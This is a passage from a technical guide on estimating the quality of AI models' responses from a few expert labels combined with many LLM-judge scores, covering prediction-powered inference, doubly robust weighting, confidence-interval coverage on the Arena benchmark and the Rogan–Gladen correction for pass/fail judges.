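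The team could instead fit f to half of the labels and compute the correction from the other half. The estimate would be valid, but with only 125 labels left for the correction, its standard error would be about 0.0175, which is larger than the standard error from ignoring the judge and averaging all 250 labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) finds that cross-fitting is consistently more powerful than setting labels aside for training and gives intervals that vary less in width.

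### Why random labelling removes the bias

Suppose f is any fixed rule, chosen without looking at the 250 labels. Take the 5,000 responses as given, and imagine repeating only the lottery that decides which of them get labels. Every response has the same chance, so the mean residual in the labelled sample equals, on average, the mean residual of all 5,000. Therefore

E[θ̂ | the n responses] = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ)] = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ,

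where every sum now runs over all n responses. The predictions cancel. What remains is the average label the team would have found by labelling everything, and its expected value is V(π) because the prompts are a random sample of what users send.

The estimate is right on average even if f is inaccurate, as long as the responses to label are picked by lottery and f is chosen independently of the labels that correct it. If f predicts the same value for every response, the estimator reduces to the mean of the 250 labels. If f predicts high labels for bad responses and low labels for good ones, the estimate is noisier but still right on average.

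Cross-fitting provides that independence because a function fitted to four folds doesn't depend on the labels in the fifth. In Landesberg and Narayan's version, the cancellation is not quite exact, because the mean prediction comes from the function fitted to all 250 labels and the residuals come from functions fitted to 200. They accept this because the full function has lower variance. The leftover bias is the average gap between the two sets of predictions, which should be small with 250 labels. A team that wants an exactly unbiased estimate can average each fold function's predictions over the unlabelled responses, add that fold's mean residual, and average the five results.

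### How much the scores reduce the error

For a fixed f, the estimate has two sources of error. The 5,000 prompts are only a sample, which would contribute a variance of σ²/n even if the team labelled every response (σ² is the variance of the labels). Labelling only m of the n responses adds the sampling error of the mean residual, which is the residual variance times (1/m − 1/n). This vanishes when m equals n. By the definition of R², the residual variance is (1 − R²)σ², so the total is

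σ²/n + (1 − R²)σ²(1/m − 1/n) = σ²[R²/n + (1 − R²)/m].

The variance of the estimate is the part of the outcome variance that the scores predict, divided by the number of responses n, plus the rest, divided by the number of labelled responses m. For the invented team, this gives 0.0625 × (0.4/5,000 + 0.6/250), or 0.000155. The standard error is the square root, about 0.0125, compared with 0.0158 from the labels alone. The team would need about 403 labels to get the same standard error without the judge.

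An unlimited supply of scores would raise that figure only to 417, because the unpredicted 60 per cent of the variance still depends on the 250 labels. With an R² of 0.15, the share that a straight line explains in Sood's sample, 250 labels combined with the judge's scores would give the same precision as about 292 labels alone. The formula holds even for a badly fitted f, if R² is calculated from the variance of its residuals. If R² is negative, using the judge gives a worse estimate than using the labels alone. The formula omits the small extra error from fitting f, which matters when calculating an interval.

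### Prediction-powered inference

The same idea has spread through the sciences as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) considers a scientist who has a few laboratory measurements and a machine-learning model that can predict the rest, such as the structures of many thousands of proteins. To estimate a mean, the scientist averages the predictions over the unlabelled cases and subtracts the rectifier, which is the average of prediction minus label over the labelled cases. The method assumes nothing about the model except that it was trained on separate data. The paper notes that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

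A judge's raw score can serve as the prediction. From the standard deviations and correlation that Sood reports, the variance of label minus raw score is about 88 per cent of the variance of the labels. That is an R² of 0.12 by the definition used here, compared with 0.15 for the best straight line. The raw scores in that sample are 0.086 too high on average, but the correction removes this bias completely. With raw scores, labelling 250 of 5,000 cases would give an estimate as precise as one from about 281 labels alone. Calibrating the scores with a straight line would add the equivalent of only about 11 more labels.

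Raw scores can also do harm. If a judge's scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to quality, subtracting them from the labels adds noise. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the predictions by a weight λ:

θ̂(λ) = mean label + λ × (mean unlabelled score − mean labelled score).

If the labelled responses have lower scores on average than the unlabelled ones, their mean label is probably slightly too low as well, and the formula raises it to compensate. With λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the judge's scores, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because the two mean scores have the same expected value.

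The λ with the lowest variance is

λ* = [Cov(Y, S)/Var(S)] × (n − m)/n,

where Cov is the covariance. This is the slope of a straight-line calibration times the unlabelled share of the responses. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the best λ as closely related to the correlation between label and prediction, and the slope is indeed that correlation times the ratio of their standard deviations. An uninformative judge has a slope of zero and gets no weight. In Sood's sample the slope is 0.67, so a team with 95 per cent of its responses unlabelled would set λ to about 0.64. When scores are plentiful and the slope is below one half, ordinary PPI is worse than the labels alone.

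The augmented estimator belongs to the same family because averaging the predictions over all n responses, instead of only the unlabelled ones, is the same as setting λ to (n − m)/n, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show algebraically. For the invented team, this is 0.95. If f gives the average label at every score, the slope of labels on predictions is 1, and 0.95 is also the best λ. The augmented estimator with a well-fitted f is therefore optimally tuned PPI++ applied to calibrated scores. When the judge is uninformative, the fitted f is nearly flat, so calibration reduces the influence of the scores as a small λ would.

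The methods differ when the relation between score and label is curved. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts responses into categories scored 1, 2 and 3, while the true outcome is continuous. They set the average outcomes of the first two categories to 1 and 2, and raised the third from 3 to 9. When the third average was 3, all the corrected methods gave intervals of the same width. As it rose, all of them kept roughly the right coverage, but ordinary PPI gave the widest intervals, a straight-line fit gave narrower ones, and a flexible fit gave the narrowest. When the third average is 9, the outcome has a variance of 13.7, and their settings imply the following residual variances.

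| Method | Prediction for each response | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| PPI | The score itself | 9 |
| PPI++ | The score times the best slope | 3 |
| Augmented estimator with a flexible f | The average outcome at that score | 1 |

To estimate the share of responses that experts would rate below 0.4, the team can use the same estimator with a label of 1 for ratings below 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Counting the calibrated scores below 0.4 would give the wrong share, usually too low, because calibrated scores are less spread out than labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend PPI to medians and regression coefficients in a similar way.

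### The efficient influence function

The word "augmented" comes from the statistics of missing data. Here, 4,750 responses have no label. A standard way to estimate a mean from incomplete data is to weight each observed value by one over its chance of being observed. Adding predictions for the missing values augments that estimate and reduces its variance.

Missing-data theory also shows how good such an estimate can get. An *influence function* describes how far each response pushes an estimate away from the true value, so that the estimate's total error is approximately the average of the pushes. The *efficient influence function* is the one with the smallest variance. In large samples, no well-behaved estimator can beat it without further assumptions. For the mean outcome, with f(S) standing for the true average label at each score, it is

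φᵢ = f(Sᵢ) − V + (n/m) Lᵢ [Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ)],

where Lᵢ is 1 if response i has a label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the true mean is 0.70 and a response has a predicted label of 0.75. Without a label, its φ is 0.05, and it raises the average over 5,000 responses by 0.00001. If its label is 0.65, its residual of −0.10 counts 20 times, because it represents itself and 19 unlabelled responses. Its φ is then −1.95, and it lowers the estimate by about 0.0004. Labelled responses with large residuals therefore account for most of the uncertainty.

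Dividing the variance of φ by n gives the formula above, σ²[R²/n + (1 − R²)/m]. The augmented estimator reaches this minimum if the fitted function approaches the true average label at every score as labels accumulate. Isotonic regression can't do this where the average label falls as the score rises. The minimum applies only to methods that use the judge's score alone, so a calibration function that also uses response length can have a lower minimum.

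### Labelling some responses more often than others

The team may want extra labels for low-scoring responses, where failures are more likely. It can choose any chance of labelling, eᵢ, for each response, provided it records the chances and none of them is zero. The estimator becomes

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ)]/eᵢ,

with the second sum over the labelled responses. A response with a one in five chance of a label counts five times when it gets one, so each response contributes its own residual on average, and the proof above still works.

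Suppose 500 of the 5,000 responses have low scores. The team labels a fifth of these, or 100, and one in thirty of the other 4,500, or 150. If the average residual is 0.10 among the low scores and −0.02 among the rest, the mean residual over all 5,000 is −0.008. A plain average over the 250 labels would give 0.028, because low scores make up two fifths of the labels but only a tenth of the responses. That error of 0.036 is almost three times the team's standard error. If f were right at every score, both averages would be close to zero and the weights would hardly matter, but the team can't assume that.

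The estimate is unstable when some responses have a very small chance of being picked for labeling. A response with a 1 in 500 chance counts 500 times if it is picked, so its residual can dominate the correction. If some kind of response has no chance of being picked, the data contain no information about its average residual.

### Raters who differ from the users

The chances are known only when the team controls who rates what. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluations in which the available raters differ from the people whose opinions matter and some raters drop out. For example, crowdworkers might be younger and better educated than the users of a healthcare chatbot, and might skip the most sensitive conversations.

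Their judge rates each response several times under different *personas*, which are instructions to answer as a person of a certain age, sex or background would. A model then predicts human ratings from these persona ratings and the characteristics of the rater and the content. If the personas are unrealistic, the model learns to rely on their ratings less.

The estimator has the same form as before. It adds the mean prediction over the target population to a weighted mean residual over the ratings actually collected. The weight for a combination of rater and content is

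how common it is in the target population, relative to the collected sample ÷ the chance that the rater completes the rating.

Since nobody set these chances in advance, the researchers have to estimate the weights. Errors in the weights don't necessarily bias the result, because the estimator has a property called *double robustness*, which means that it is enough for either the weights or the predictions to be right. If the weights are right, the weighted residuals have the same average as the residuals in the target population, and the errors in the predictions cancel as they did in the lottery proof. If the predictions are right, the residuals average zero for every combination of rater and content, so wrong weights add no bias. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. If no weight or prediction is off by more than 0.1, the bias can't exceed 0.01.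 For valid intervals, this average product must shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. In the invented team's lottery, the weights are known exactly, so the prediction errors cancel for any f.

Estimating the weights is hard when the content is text. The obvious method estimates the numerator and the denominator separately and then divides, which produces wild values wherever the denominator is small. Guerdan and colleagues instead choose the weight function β that minimises

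E_source[C β²] − 2 E_target[β],

where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, this equals the mean squared distance between β and the true weights over the completed ratings. They can therefore minimise that distance without knowing the true weights.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets. One was fully synthetic, and another used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, a dataset of people chatting with language models, with GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, a safety dataset, with 25 human ratings each. In the PRISM test, the collected ratings came from conversations on controversial topics and the target was unguided conversation. The researchers varied the mismatch between the populations, the dropout rate and the quality of the personas, and ran 40 trials per setting. One of the methods they compared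 was recalibrated PPI (RePPI), which replaces the single weight λ with a flexible fitted model. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the collected human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, numerator and denominator estimated separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
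| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ assumes a random labelled sample, so its near-zero coverage is consistent with its theory and shows that its intervals can fail badly when that assumption doesn't hold. The doubly robust intervals are wider than RePPI's on DICES, at 0.09 compared with 0.05, but their centres are more accurate, with an average error of 0.02 compared with 0.04. Their coverage is still only 86 per cent, well below the nominal 95 per cent.

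The researchers created most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to human ratings. When they used real models as judges on DICES, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.23 for GPT-4o mini and 0.43 for GPT-5. Coverage was better with judges that correlated more strongly with human ratings, and the doubly robust method had higher coverage than RePPI with every judge.

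The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike on average, even if they come from different populations. Paid crowdworkers and worried patients of the same age and sex may rate it differently, and weighting by age and sex can't correct for that. Choosing raters and responses at random, when possible, is much safer than correcting a poor sample afterwards.

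### Comparing two policies on the same prompts

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new system prompt improves its assistant. The team can run the assistant with the old and new prompts on the same 5,000 user prompts, have experts rate both responses to 250 of those user prompts, and apply the augmented estimator to the difference in each pair. The mean predicted difference comes from all 5,000 pairs, and the correction comes from the 250 labelled pairs. Because both policies have labels, the correction works even if the calibration function is accurate for only one of them.

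Using the same prompts for both policies helps because some prompts are hard for any assistant, and that difficulty largely cancels in the difference. If the labels of the two responses have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, and 250 labelled pairs alone give a standard error of 0.0158. With separate prompts for each policy, the standard error would be 0.0224. The judge's scores reduce the error further, by an amount that depends on the R² for differences. This R² may be lower than the R² for single responses, because some of the judge's predictive power may come from distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones.

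Sood proposes estimating the *win rate* instead, which is the share of prompts on which policy A's response is better than policy B's, with ties counting half. This requires the judge's comparisons to be meaningful, but not its scale. The win rate can also rank the two policies differently from their means. If A wins by 0.05 on 60 per cent of prompts and loses by 0.20 on the rest, its win rate is 0.6 but its mean is 0.05 lower than B's.

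Sood's method converts either the judge's direct comparison of two responses or the margin between their separate scores into a probability of winning. One suggested conversion is the symmetric logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), where z is the margin. Fitting the curve to pairs from the Arena sample gives β = 4.26, so the oracle has about a 60 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scored response when the margin is 0.1, and about 78 per cent when it is 0.3. Averaging these probabilities over all prompts gives the win rate.

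This estimate averages calibrated scores without a residual correction, so it is right only if the calibration curve is right. For example, the curve gives every tie a probability of one half, and the judge tied on 47 per cent of the 49 same-prompt comparisons in Sood's data. If policy A won 60 per cent of those ties, the ties alone would make the estimate almost 0.05 too low. Adding the mean residual from pairs chosen at random for labelling would remove the bias.

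In about 111,000 pairs formed from the 480 labelled responses, the judge and the oracle preferred the same response 73.6 per cent of the time when the judge didn't tie. These pairs reuse the same responses and mostly compare answers to different prompts. When both responses answered the same prompt, the judge agreed with the oracle on 22 of the 26 pairs without a tie, or 84.6 per cent. But 18 of those 26 pairs involved the deliberately unhelpful policy, and the judge got all 18 right. It agreed with the oracle on four of the other eight. The data show that the judge can recognise a terrible response, but eight pairs are too few to show whether it can choose between two decent ones.

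### Metrics built from several judgments

Sometimes one outcome combines several judgments. For example, search engineers use Precision@K, the share of a query's top K results that are relevant. People and automated judges assess one document at a time, but Precision@K is calculated for the whole query. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) adapts PPI++ to this case by computing one residual per query.

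Suppose a judge gives the top four results relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The predicted Precision@4 is their average, 0.6. If a person finds two of the four relevant, the label is 0.5 and the residual is −0.1. Divekar's general formula covers every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant documents, which would be impossible to compute for millions of documents. Only the K retrieved documents affect the metric, so the calculation needs just 2ᴷ patterns, or 16 for the top four.

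The formula assumes that the judge's errors on different documents are independent. This assumption does not affect Precision@K, because the expected value of an average depends only on each document's probability of being relevant. It would matter for a metric such as whether at least one result is relevant. A wrong assumption would then make the predictions less accurate, but the correction from randomly labelled queries would still remove the bias.

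On ESCI, a benchmark of shopping searches, Divekar combined 30 human-labelled queries with 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. The standard error of Precision@4 fell from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points. By the variance formula above, this implies an R² of about 0.38, so the 30 labels gave the same precision as about 48 labels would alone. The standard error was nearly the same with only 3,000 judged queries. This is consistent with the formula, since the limited number of judged queries contributes less than 1 per cent of the variance at that size.

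Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system from 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgments. The judge's scores alone could not separate the versions because they were too high for all three. The corrected estimates put one version first, and in a live test that version raised daily sales by 4.07 per cent. One correct ranking is modest evidence for the method, because three versions can be ranked in only six ways and sales depend on more than the relevance of the top results.

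## Which confidence intervals contain the truth as often as they claim?

The invented team's augmented estimate is 0.703, with a standard error of about 0.0125, so its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.73. Intervals like this contain the policy's mean outcome 95 per cent of the time only if the standard error accounts for every source of random variation in the estimate.

### Three sources of error

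If the team repeated the whole exercise, its estimate would change for three reasons. Users would send a different 5,000 prompts, and the assistant would write different responses to them. The lottery would pick a different 250 responses to label. The calibration function f would also differ because it is fitted to those labels.

The variance formula in the previous section covers the first two sources of error. For the invented team, the limited number of prompts adds 0.000005 to the variance and the limited number of labels adds 0.00015. Fitting f adds a little more. If the fitted function is typically 0.05 away from the true average label at a given score, the variance of the residuals rises from 0.0375 to 0.04, and the standard error rises by about 3 per cent.

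Fitting f matters much more for the simpler *plug-in estimate*, which averages the calibrated scores and adds no residual correction. The labels then affect the estimate only through f, so chance variation in the labelled sample becomes error in f. Landesberg and Narayan split the variance of the plug-in estimate into *evaluation variance*, which would remain if f were known exactly, and *calibration variance*, which comes from fitting it. On the Arena benchmark, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, calibration variance was about 90 per cent of the total.

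### Why more scores can't rescue the naive interval

The naive interval doesn't account for the judge's bias, so scoring more responses narrows it around the wrong value and makes it less likely to contain the truth. Suppose the team's raw judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are 0.05 too high on average.

| Responses scored | Margin of the naive interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.055 | 58% |
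| 200 | ±0.028 | 6% |
| 1,000 | ±0.012 | 0% |
| 5,000 | ±0.006 | 0% |

With 50 responses, the interval is wide enough to contain the true mean more than half the time, but with 5,000 it almost never does, because it has narrowed around a value that is 0.05 too high.

On the Arena benchmark, the naive intervals had 0 per cent coverage. Their average standard error was 0.0039, while the typical error of the raw judge mean was 0.083, about 21 times as large. Chen and colleagues also found 0 per cent coverage in simulations with a biased judge.

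### Treating the calibration function as known

Calibration removes most of the bias, but an interval that treats f as known can still be far too narrow. For the invented team, a calculation that includes only the evaluation variance gives the mean of 5,000 calibrated scores a standard error of 0.0022. The true standard error is about 0.0125. A 95 per cent interval (±1.96 standard errors) based on the smaller value contains the truth only about 28 per cent of the time.

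A larger study wouldn't improve coverage if the team kept labelling the same fraction of responses. With 50,000 scores and 2,500 labels, the calculated and true standard errors would shrink by the same factor, and coverage would still be 28 per cent. Scoring 50,000 responses with only the original 250 labels would lower coverage, because the calculated standard error would shrink while the true one hardly changed.

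### The delete-one-fold jackknife

A *jackknife* estimates how much a result depends on the data by leaving out part of the data at a time. Landesberg and Narayan's version measures the calibration variance. It divides the labelled sample into K folds (five by default), refits f without each fold in turn, and recalculates the mean calibrated score with each refitted function. If the estimate without fold k is V₍₋ₖ₎ and the average of the K estimates is V̄, the calibration variance is

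[(K − 1)/K] × Σ (V₍₋ₖ₎ − V̄)².

Suppose the invented team's five estimates are 0.713, 0.696, 0.709, 0.700 and 0.707. Their average is 0.705, and the squared deviations add up to 0.00019. Multiplying by 4/5 gives a calibration variance of 0.000152. The team adds the evaluation variance of 0.000005 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.0125.

The ordinary sample variance of those five numbers is only 0.0000475, less than a third of the jackknife's figure. The jackknife uses a larger multiplier because any two of the five functions share 150 of the 200 labels used to fit each one, so they differ much less than functions fitted to entirely new samples would.

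### The bootstrap over whole prompts

The jackknife changes only the labels used to fit f. Landesberg and Narayan's bootstrap, which section 2 adapted to R², repeats more of the study. For the mean outcome, it uses the augmented estimator instead of the plug-in estimate:

1. Draw whole prompts with replacement, and redraw if the resample has fewer than 30 labels.
2. Refit f and recalculate the augmented estimate, including the cross-fitted residual correction.
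3. Repeat until there are 2,000 estimates, and sort them. The interval runs from the 50th smallest to the 1,950th.

All three sources of error now vary from one resample to the next: the prompts, the labels and the calibration function. The number of labels also varies, and for the invented team it would usually be between 220 and 280. Because the interval comes from the sorted estimates, it can extend further on one side than on the other.

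The 30-label minimum can't have worked as written in the smallest Arena setting, unless labels from several policies counted towards it. That setting had 250 prompts with 5 per cent labelled, or about 12 labels for one policy. A resample of those prompts would contain at least 30 labels less than once in 10,000 draws.

### The analytic interval

An *analytic interval* comes from a formula for the standard error and needs no resampling. The usual starting point is φ, the efficient influence function from the previous section. The team calculates φ for every response, using cross-fitted predictions in the residuals and its own estimate in place of the true mean. It then adds up the φ values within each prompt, squares each prompt's total, adds the squares, and divides by n²:

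variance = (1/n²) Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} φᵢ)²,

where c runs over the prompts. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Landesberg and Narayan give the clustered formula in an appendix.

The interval's coverage depends on the residual term of φ, which only labelled responses have. For the invented team, the variance of φ is 0.775, with 0.025 from the calibrated scores and 0.75 from the residual term. Without the residual term, the formula gives the interval that treats f as known, which contains the truth only 28 per cent of the time. Cross-fitted residuals are more spread out when f is poorly estimated, so they widen the interval to account for most of the error from fitting f.

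Landesberg and Narayan's Python package, cje-eval, now uses an analytic interval by default, and users have to request the bootstrap. According to the package's 2026 documentation, *CJE*, the default intervals are clustered by prompt and include the uncertainty from fitting the calibration to a limited number of labels.

This departs from the paper's practical advice, which is always to use the bootstrap with the augmented estimator. But the paper compared the bootstrap with only two alternatives, the interval that treats f as known and the jackknife. Neither included the residual correction, so their poor results are not evidence against an analytic interval that includes it. Such an interval is also quicker to compute than 2,000 refits and doesn't depend on a resampling seed.

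All these intervals assume that the team decided in advance when to calculate them. A team that recalculates as labels arrive and stops when it likes the result needs a different kind of interval.

### Responses that share a prompt

Both the bootstrap and the analytic interval treat the prompt as the unit of sampling. This matters only when the team collects several responses to the same prompt, because a judge that misunderstands the prompt can make a similar error on all of them.

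Suppose the team's 5,000 responses consist of five to each of 1,000 prompts. It could label one response to each of 250 prompts, or all five responses to each of 50 prompts. If residuals for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the second plan multiplies the variance of the mean residual by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so its 250 labels give only as much precision as about 83 independent ones. A 95 per cent interval that ignored the clustering would contain the true mean residual only about 74 per cent of the time. Clustering the standard errors by prompt gives an interval of the right width, but spreading the labels over more prompts gives a narrower one.

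Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) examines the same structure in a simpler setting, with several model outputs for each input. It compares five bootstrap schemes on simulated data by how closely their coverage matches the intended level and how narrow their intervals are. glide's *Scientific Validity of Clustered PPI++ for Mean Estimation* also uses simulation to test an interval that combines a few labelled clusters with a cheap and possibly biased proxy. A team with an unusual design can simulate data like its own with a known mean and count how often the interval contains that mean.

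Clustering also affects comparisons between policies. *CJE* includes a synthetic example in which two policies answer the same 20 prompts and only ten responses, all from the production policy, have labels.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate policy | 0.824 | 0.766 to 0.882 |
| Production policy | 0.786 | 0.696 to 0.876 |
| Difference | +0.038 | −0.027 to +0.102 |

If the errors in the two means were independent, the margin for the difference would be about 0.107. The software reports about 0.065 because the policies share their prompts and calibration function, so part of the error cancels in the difference.

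The candidate has the narrower interval even though nobody labelled any of its responses. According to the documentation, this interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling prompts and fitting f, but not for the chance that a calibration learned on the production policy is wrong for the candidate. The interval for the difference leaves out that chance too. If fewer than four prompts have labels, the package doesn't calibrate and returns the raw judge mean, marked as uncalibrated.

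### What the theory guarantees

Landesberg and Narayan's proof for the jackknife assumes that a small change in f changes the estimate roughly in proportion. Isotonic regression doesn't fit this assumption neatly, which complicates the formal guarantee. When a label forms a step by itself, changing the label changes the fitted value by the same amount, but once that step merges with a neighbour of equal size, the fitted value changes by only half as much.

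The analytic interval is more reliable for the augmented estimator, whose correction uses labels that f was not fitted to. Errors in f therefore mostly add spread to the residuals, and the interval accounts for that spread. The large-sample argument requires f to converge as labels accumulate, but not to respond smoothly to every label. Isotonic regression's estimate of the average label at any single score converges rather slowly, but Landesberg and Narayan note that averages of its predictions typically converge at the usual square-root rate.

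These are still arguments about large samples. They don't show how well an interval works with 12 labels, or with 50.

### Coverage on the Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan therefore counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value at several sample sizes. The bootstrap figures below come from 2,000 resamples.

| Prompts | Labels | f treated as known | Jackknife | Bootstrap |
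|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 12 | 21% | 85% | 93% |
| 250 | about 62 | 43% | 86% | 97% |
| 500 | 25 | 28% | 89% | 97% |
| 500 | 125 | 40% | 84% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 35% | 83% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 125 | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 625 | 52% | 85% | 99% |

Intervals that treated f as known contained the truth between 15 and 52 per cent of the time. At each sample size, coverage was higher with 25 per cent of responses labelled than with 5 per cent, but it didn't improve consistently as the samples grew. This fits the calculation for the invented team, in which coverage depended on the fraction labelled, not the size of the study.

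The jackknife intervals had 70 to 89 per cent coverage. Part of the shortfall comes from estimating a variance from only five numbers. Even with everything else right, such an interval would have about 88 per cent coverage, and would have to extend 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96 to reach 95. Landesberg and Narayan also blame bias in the plug-in estimate, but their diagnostics suggest that this is the smaller problem. With 5 per cent of responses labelled, the estimates were on average 0.48 calculated standard errors too high, which would lower the coverage of an otherwise correct interval only to about 92 per cent. But the standard deviation of the errors was 3.1 calculated standard errors when it should have been 1, so the intervals were much too narrow.

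For the bootstrap with the augmented estimator, the same standard deviation was 0.98 and coverage was 93 to 99 per cent. Using 500 resamples instead of 2,000 changed no figure by more than two percentage points, so a team short of time could use 500 with little loss.

A useful interval needs to be narrow as well as have good coverage. One method that reweights old logs had 98 per cent coverage on the Arena benchmark, but its average margin was about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it put only 38 per cent of policy pairs in the right order. The *interval score* accounts for both width and coverage. For a 95 per cent interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the truth, if it misses, so lower is better. The interval score was 0.74 for the reweighting method and 2.96 for the naive interval. It was 0.05 for calibrated scores on fresh responses, even with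 intervals that covered the truth only 85 per cent of the time.

### Why the main table shows 85 per cent

The 85 per cent figure comes from Landesberg and Narayan's main results table, which lists 85.0 per cent for the version calibrated on scores alone and 86.1 per cent for the version that also uses length. Another table in the same paper lists 95 per cent for both.

The second table specifies the bootstrap with the augmented estimator. The main table doesn't name its method, but it probably uses jackknife intervals around the plug-in estimate, because its figures resemble the jackknife's, which averaged 80, 80, 84 and 87 per cent as the labelled fraction rose from 5 to 50 per cent. If so, a reader who takes the 85 per cent as the performance of the recommended interval will underrate it.

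### How far the coverage figures can be trusted

Landesberg and Narayan report that each of their pooled coverage figures comes from 600 experiments, covering four sample sizes, 50 random seeds and three policies. Each figure in the table above covers a single sample size, so it should be based on 150 intervals. If those intervals were independent, the figure for a method with true coverage of 95 per cent would vary by about 1.8 percentage points by chance. But the three policies in a run answer the same prompts, so their errors are related, and the chance variation could be as large as three points, the amount expected from only 50 independent intervals. The differences between rows in the bootstrap column could therefore be mostly noise, but the differences between the bootstrap and the other two methods are far too large to be explained that way.

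All the runs also use the same pool of 4,961 prompts, the same judge and the same oracle. More seeds would make the coverage estimate for this pool more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the result holds for other prompts or for human labels.

Measured coverage also depends on what value the benchmark uses as the truth. The paper calls this value the oracle ground truth without formally defining it, and *CJE* calls it the reference mean. It is presumably the average of GPT-5's labels over all 4,961 prompts.

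If the reference mean is computed from the same pool that the samples are drawn from, the test is easier than the one a real team faces. A sample of 2,500 prompts contains half the pool, so its mean tends to be closer to the pool's mean than to the mean over everything users might ask. The intervals are wide enough to cover the larger error, which makes them too wide for the smaller one. In the extreme case, a run that uses the whole pool with every label gets the reference mean exactly, so any interval around its estimate counts as a success.

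The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Measured against the mean of a pool of N prompts, the variance of the augmented estimate is smaller than the usual formula gives by σ²/N. Taking R² as 0.15, the straight-line figure from Sood's sample, an interval with exactly 95 per cent coverage for a new population would show the following coverage in samples of 2,500:

| Labels | Expected coverage of the pool's mean |
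|---|---|
| 125 | 95.3% |
| 625 | 96.6% |
| 1,250 | 97.8% |

The bootstrap's reported figures for the first two rows are 97 and 99 per cent. The standard deviation of its errors, in units of the calculated standard error, fell from 0.98 with 5 per cent of responses labelled to 0.92 with 50 per cent. The finite pool alone would make it fall from 0.99 to 0.94. If the truth were the mean of each run's own sample, the figure with 50 per cent labelled would be about 0.68. The reported values could be off by about 0.03 by chance, so the match is only suggestive, but it supports the view that the pool's mean is the truth and that the bootstrap's coverage above 95 per cent is partly an artefact.

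Landesberg and Narayan suggest that coverage may be better than it looks because GPT-5's labels contain random noise. This noise is unlikely to matter much, since averaging 4,961 labels removes nearly all of it from the reference mean.

The same caution applies to the software's new default. *CJE* reports average coverage of 93.9 per cent for the score-only version and 95.6 per cent for the version that also uses response length. These figures come from what it calls a corrected rerun over 25 combinations of sample size and label fraction, with 50 seeds each. If these are the combinations in the paper, several use most or all of the pool, and an interval with exactly 95 per cent coverage for new prompts would average between 96 and 97 per cent in the rerun. Coverage on new prompts is therefore probably two or three points below the nominal 95 per cent for the score-only default, and about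 one point below for the version with length.

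## What changes when the judge only says right or wrong?

Many automated judges mark an answer right or wrong, or pick the better of two responses, instead of giving a score. Experts often label responses the same way. If a good response gets an oracle label of 1 and a bad one gets 0, the policy's mean outcome is the share of its responses that are good, written θ. The augmented estimator, which adds a mean residual to a mean prediction, still works with these labels. An older correction from epidemiology also works, and uses the labels to measure the judge's error rates separately for good and bad responses.

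### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good responses it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad responses it fails. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 500 of a policy's 1,000 responses are good. The judge passes 450 of the good responses and 150 of the bad ones, so its pass rate is 60 per cent, although only 50 per cent of the responses are good.

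In general, the pass rate p combines correct passes and wrong ones:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For this judge, that is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50 per cent.

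The raw pass rate can be too high or too low. This judge would pass 30 per cent of the responses if none were good and 90 per cent if all were. Its pass rate is right only when 75 per cent are good, because the wrong passes and wrong failures then cancel. It is too high when fewer are good and too low when more are. The pass rate also understates differences between policies, since a true difference of ten percentage points changes it by only six.

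### Dividing by a number close to zero

The denominator, often called Youden's J, is the pass rate among good responses minus the pass rate among bad ones. Here it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If J is zero, the judge passes good and bad responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about quality.

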